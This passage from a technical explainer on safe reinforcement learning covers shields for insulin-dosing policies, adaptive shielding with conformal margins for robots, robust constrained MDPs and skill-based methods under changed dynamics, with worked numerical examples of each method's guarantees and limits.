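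The guarantee depends on this assumption about the network. On simulated days held back from training, the network's average error was 2.8 mg/dL, well within the margin. But a separate analysis of test patients found average errors between 8.1 and 30.0 mg/dL, and above 10 in five of the nine groups. The error was largest for children with type 1 diabetes, for whom the assumption could hold only if nearly all the large errors were underestimates. Fitting the network's weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

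Even a reliable network would leave some risk, because the guarantee applies to each decision separately. A policy makes 288 decisions a day, so with α = 1%, the bound would still allow low blood sugar to follow about three of them.

As with other risk predictors, prediction errors can be more common among permitted actions than among all actions. If α is an average over many situations, it does not limit the share of permitted actions that are dangerous.

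The theorem covers only actions that pass the check, but the policy can still take the others. The researchers chose a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 for each algorithm. A penalty of 5 divides a flagged action's weight by about 148. If the policy gave a flagged dose a 99% probability and the unflagged alternatives 1% in total, the flagged dose would still have a 40% chance after rescaling. A penalty of 15 would reduce this chance to about 0.003%. But if the shield flags every pair it has checked, the penalty makes unchecked doses more likely.

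The shield also pauses its predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small prediction errors in that range led it to recommend emergency food repeatedly. The simulator rejects insulin when blood sugar is below 70, but between 70 and 80 the policy can recommend a small dose without any check on whether it would take the patient below 70.

### Inferring new conditions from recent movements

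A robot can use its own recent movements to estimate how conditions have changed. In their work on adaptive shielding, Kwon and colleagues simulated robots whose mass, friction, gravity and other properties changed between episodes. The robots could not measure these properties directly.

The shield predicts the next state ŝ as a weighted sum:

ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The functions g are neural networks trained on 1,000 episodes recorded under varied conditions. They stay fixed afterwards, and the shield fits only the weights b to recent movements.

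For example, suppose a cart's next speed is b₁ × speed + b₂ × throttle. If the cart coasts from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s in one step, b₁ is 0.8. If full throttle (a value of 1) then raises its speed from 1.6 to 1.78 m/s, b₂ is 0.5. On ice, the coasting measurement might give b₁ = 0.98, and the shield would predict a longer slide. The policy also receives b₁ and b₂, so it can change its behaviour without retraining.

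The shield adds a safety margin based on the size of its recent prediction errors. This technique is called conformal prediction. If δ is the accepted chance that an error exceeds the margin, and there are t past errors, the margin Γ is the q-th smallest of them, where:

q = (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Suppose the last nine errors were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 9 cm, and δ is 20%. Then q is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest error, 6 cm. If the robot must stay 30 cm from obstacles, the shield requires a predicted distance of more than 30 + 2 × 6 = 42 cm. It counts the margin twice because the predictions for the robot and the obstacle can both be wrong.

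When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and picks at random among the safest that pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the largest predicted distance after subtracting the margin.

The basic conformal guarantee assumes that errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A robot's errors usually don't meet this assumption, since they may be small on open floor and large beside an obstacle, where accuracy matters most. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. This is meant to keep the long-run share of errors that exceed the margin at the chosen level, but those errors could still cluster near obstacles.

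The margin also needs data from the current episode. With the experiments' δ of 2%, the formula needs at least 49 past errors. The robots collected errors for the first 100 steps of each episode without using the margin, even though this was also when their weights were based on the least data.

Kwon and colleagues prove this bound on the average cost per step over an infinitely long run, where each unsafe step costs at most 1:

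average cost ≤ δ + e(1 − δ)

Here e is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the check. If some action always passes, the bound is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. If none passes on a fifth of steps, the bound rises to 21.6%. The theorem does not limit e, and the shield checks only one or two steps ahead, so it may not keep the robot out of states where no action passes. For example, the car 30 m from an obstacle could pass several more checks before every action failed.

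Even the 2% bound would improve little on training alone. On a task where a simple robot moved to a goal, the unshielded policy was unsafe on 2.5% of steps late in training. Adding the shield and a training bonus for safer actions lowered this to between 2.0% and 2.3%, depending on how many actions the shield sampled. For a simulated car on the same task, the rate was 2.2% without these additions and between 1.8% and 2.7% with them, so some settings made it worse.

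Kwon and colleagues then tested the policies on physical properties outside the training range. In training, they had multiplied each property by a factor between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests generally used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and three of the four tasks had two extra hazards. The shield combined with the training bonus was consistently among the best at balancing reward against violations, even though the competing methods had access to the true factors. The comparison appears as a plot without a table of violation rates, and the extra hazards make it hard to isolate the effect of the changed properties.

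Knowing the conditions exactly would not solve the whole problem. In another experiment, six algorithms received the true factors as inputs. For one robot, their combined cost measure during training was still 38.4 when the factors varied, compared with 18.0 when they stayed fixed. Their reward also fell, from 25.9 to 16.5.

### A cost limit for every plausible model

A designer can also prepare for changed dynamics before deployment by making the policy meet its limit in a whole set of possible environments. This gives a robust constrained Markov decision process:

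maximise the lowest J(π, P) over all P in U

subject to J_C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

Here P is a model of the transition probabilities, and J and J_C are the policy's expected total reward and cost under that model. U is the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as all transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. *Fuz-RL* (2026) defines it as every model within a chosen distance of a best-guess model.

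Suppose the risk on the short route could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, while the long route's risk is known to be 1%. The robust policy must satisfy 0.15p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05, so it takes the short route with probability p = 2/7. The table compares it with a policy designed for a risk of exactly 10%:

| Policy | Average reward | Falls if the risk is 5% | Falls if it is 10% | Falls if it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
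| Designed for 10% | 7.78 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Robust | 7.14 | 2.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Robustness reduces the reward by about 8% here, even if the risk turns out to be 5%. A wider set of models reduces the reward further. If the short route's risk could be as high as 30%, the reward would drop to about 6.55. If the long route's risk could reach 6%, no policy would meet the limit in every model. A set that is too narrow makes a policy look safer than it is. With a true risk of 25%, the robot would fall on 7.9% of crossings under the robust policy in the table.

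Many robotics researchers instead train a policy in simulators with randomly varied properties, which is called domain randomisation. If half the simulators give the short route a 5% risk and half give it 15%, the average is 10%. The policy that meets its limit on average is then the one in the first row, which breaks the limit in every simulator with the higher risk. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that the real cost can exceed the limit for this reason, so it trains the policy against a pessimistic upper bound on cost. If that bound covers the difference between the simulators and reality, the policy also meets its limit on the real robot.

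Robust methods can be more cautious than the true uncertainty requires. They usually let the worst case vary independently for each state and action, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In effect, they plan as if an opponent picked the most harmful outcome every time. Suppose a drone takes 8 minutes to fly one way with the wind and 12 minutes against it. If the wind is steady, the round trip takes 20 minutes whichever way it blows. But a planner that treats the worst case for each leg independently assumes a headwind both ways, so it has to allow 24 minutes of battery.

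Researchers accept this caution because it makes the calculation manageable. Without such an assumption, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard, according to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025), so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Training is harder too, because the duality gap may no longer be zero under uncertainty. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* does not rely on a zero gap, but it assumes that the algorithm can already compute a policy's worst-case value.

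An uncertainty set over transition probabilities does not protect against a hazard that the cost function omits. If the cost function counts only falls, the robust policy would limit the number of falls under every transition model in the set but still break the vase under all of them.

### Skills in new conditions

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP only on the simulated robots used to make its recordings. None of their experiments varied a robot's weight, the friction of the floor or the hazards. SAFER transferred to new tasks, but a new task for the same arm is a different challenge from a heavier load or a slippery floor.

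SSkP's policy and risk predictor keep learning during online training, but its decoder and skill prior stay fixed, so a skill vector still produces the same ten motor commands after the dynamics change. The policy can learn to choose other vectors, but there may be no suitable skill if, for example, every recorded stride is too long for a wet floor.

The risk predictor needs new violations to learn about new dangers, so the robot must fall on the wet floor to produce the first positive examples from it. The old recordings also remain in the training data. Suppose the robot took a long stride 200 times on a dry floor without falling, then took the same stride 20 times on the wet floor and fell ten times. The true risk on the wet floor is about 50%, but the combined data show ten falls in 220 strides, or about 4.5%. If the robot's sensors do not distinguish the floors, the predictor cannot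 separate the two sets of examples. Positive-unlabelled learning weights the examples differently but does not supply the missing information about the floor.

A designer could give the predictor the weights that an adaptive shield infers from recent movements. The predictor could then estimate different risks for the same stride on different floors, provided its training data included falls under varied conditions. To avoid real falls, the owner could collect this data in a simulator.

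Adding a conformal margin would take longer for whole skills than for single actions. With δ = 2%, the formula requires 49 past errors. A robot that checks every action can collect them in 49 steps, but one that compares predictions with results only at the end of each ten-step skill needs 490 steps, almost half of a 1,000-step episode.

Plans with a separate contract for each skill are easier to repair. If a plan has five skills that each succeed 99% of the time, and a new floor lowers one of them to 90%, the plan's success rate drops from 95% to about 86%. The owner can retest each skill on the new floor and retrain only the one that no longer meets its contract. However, 300 test runs of the weakened skill would include about 30 failures, so the owner needs to run them where failures do no harm.
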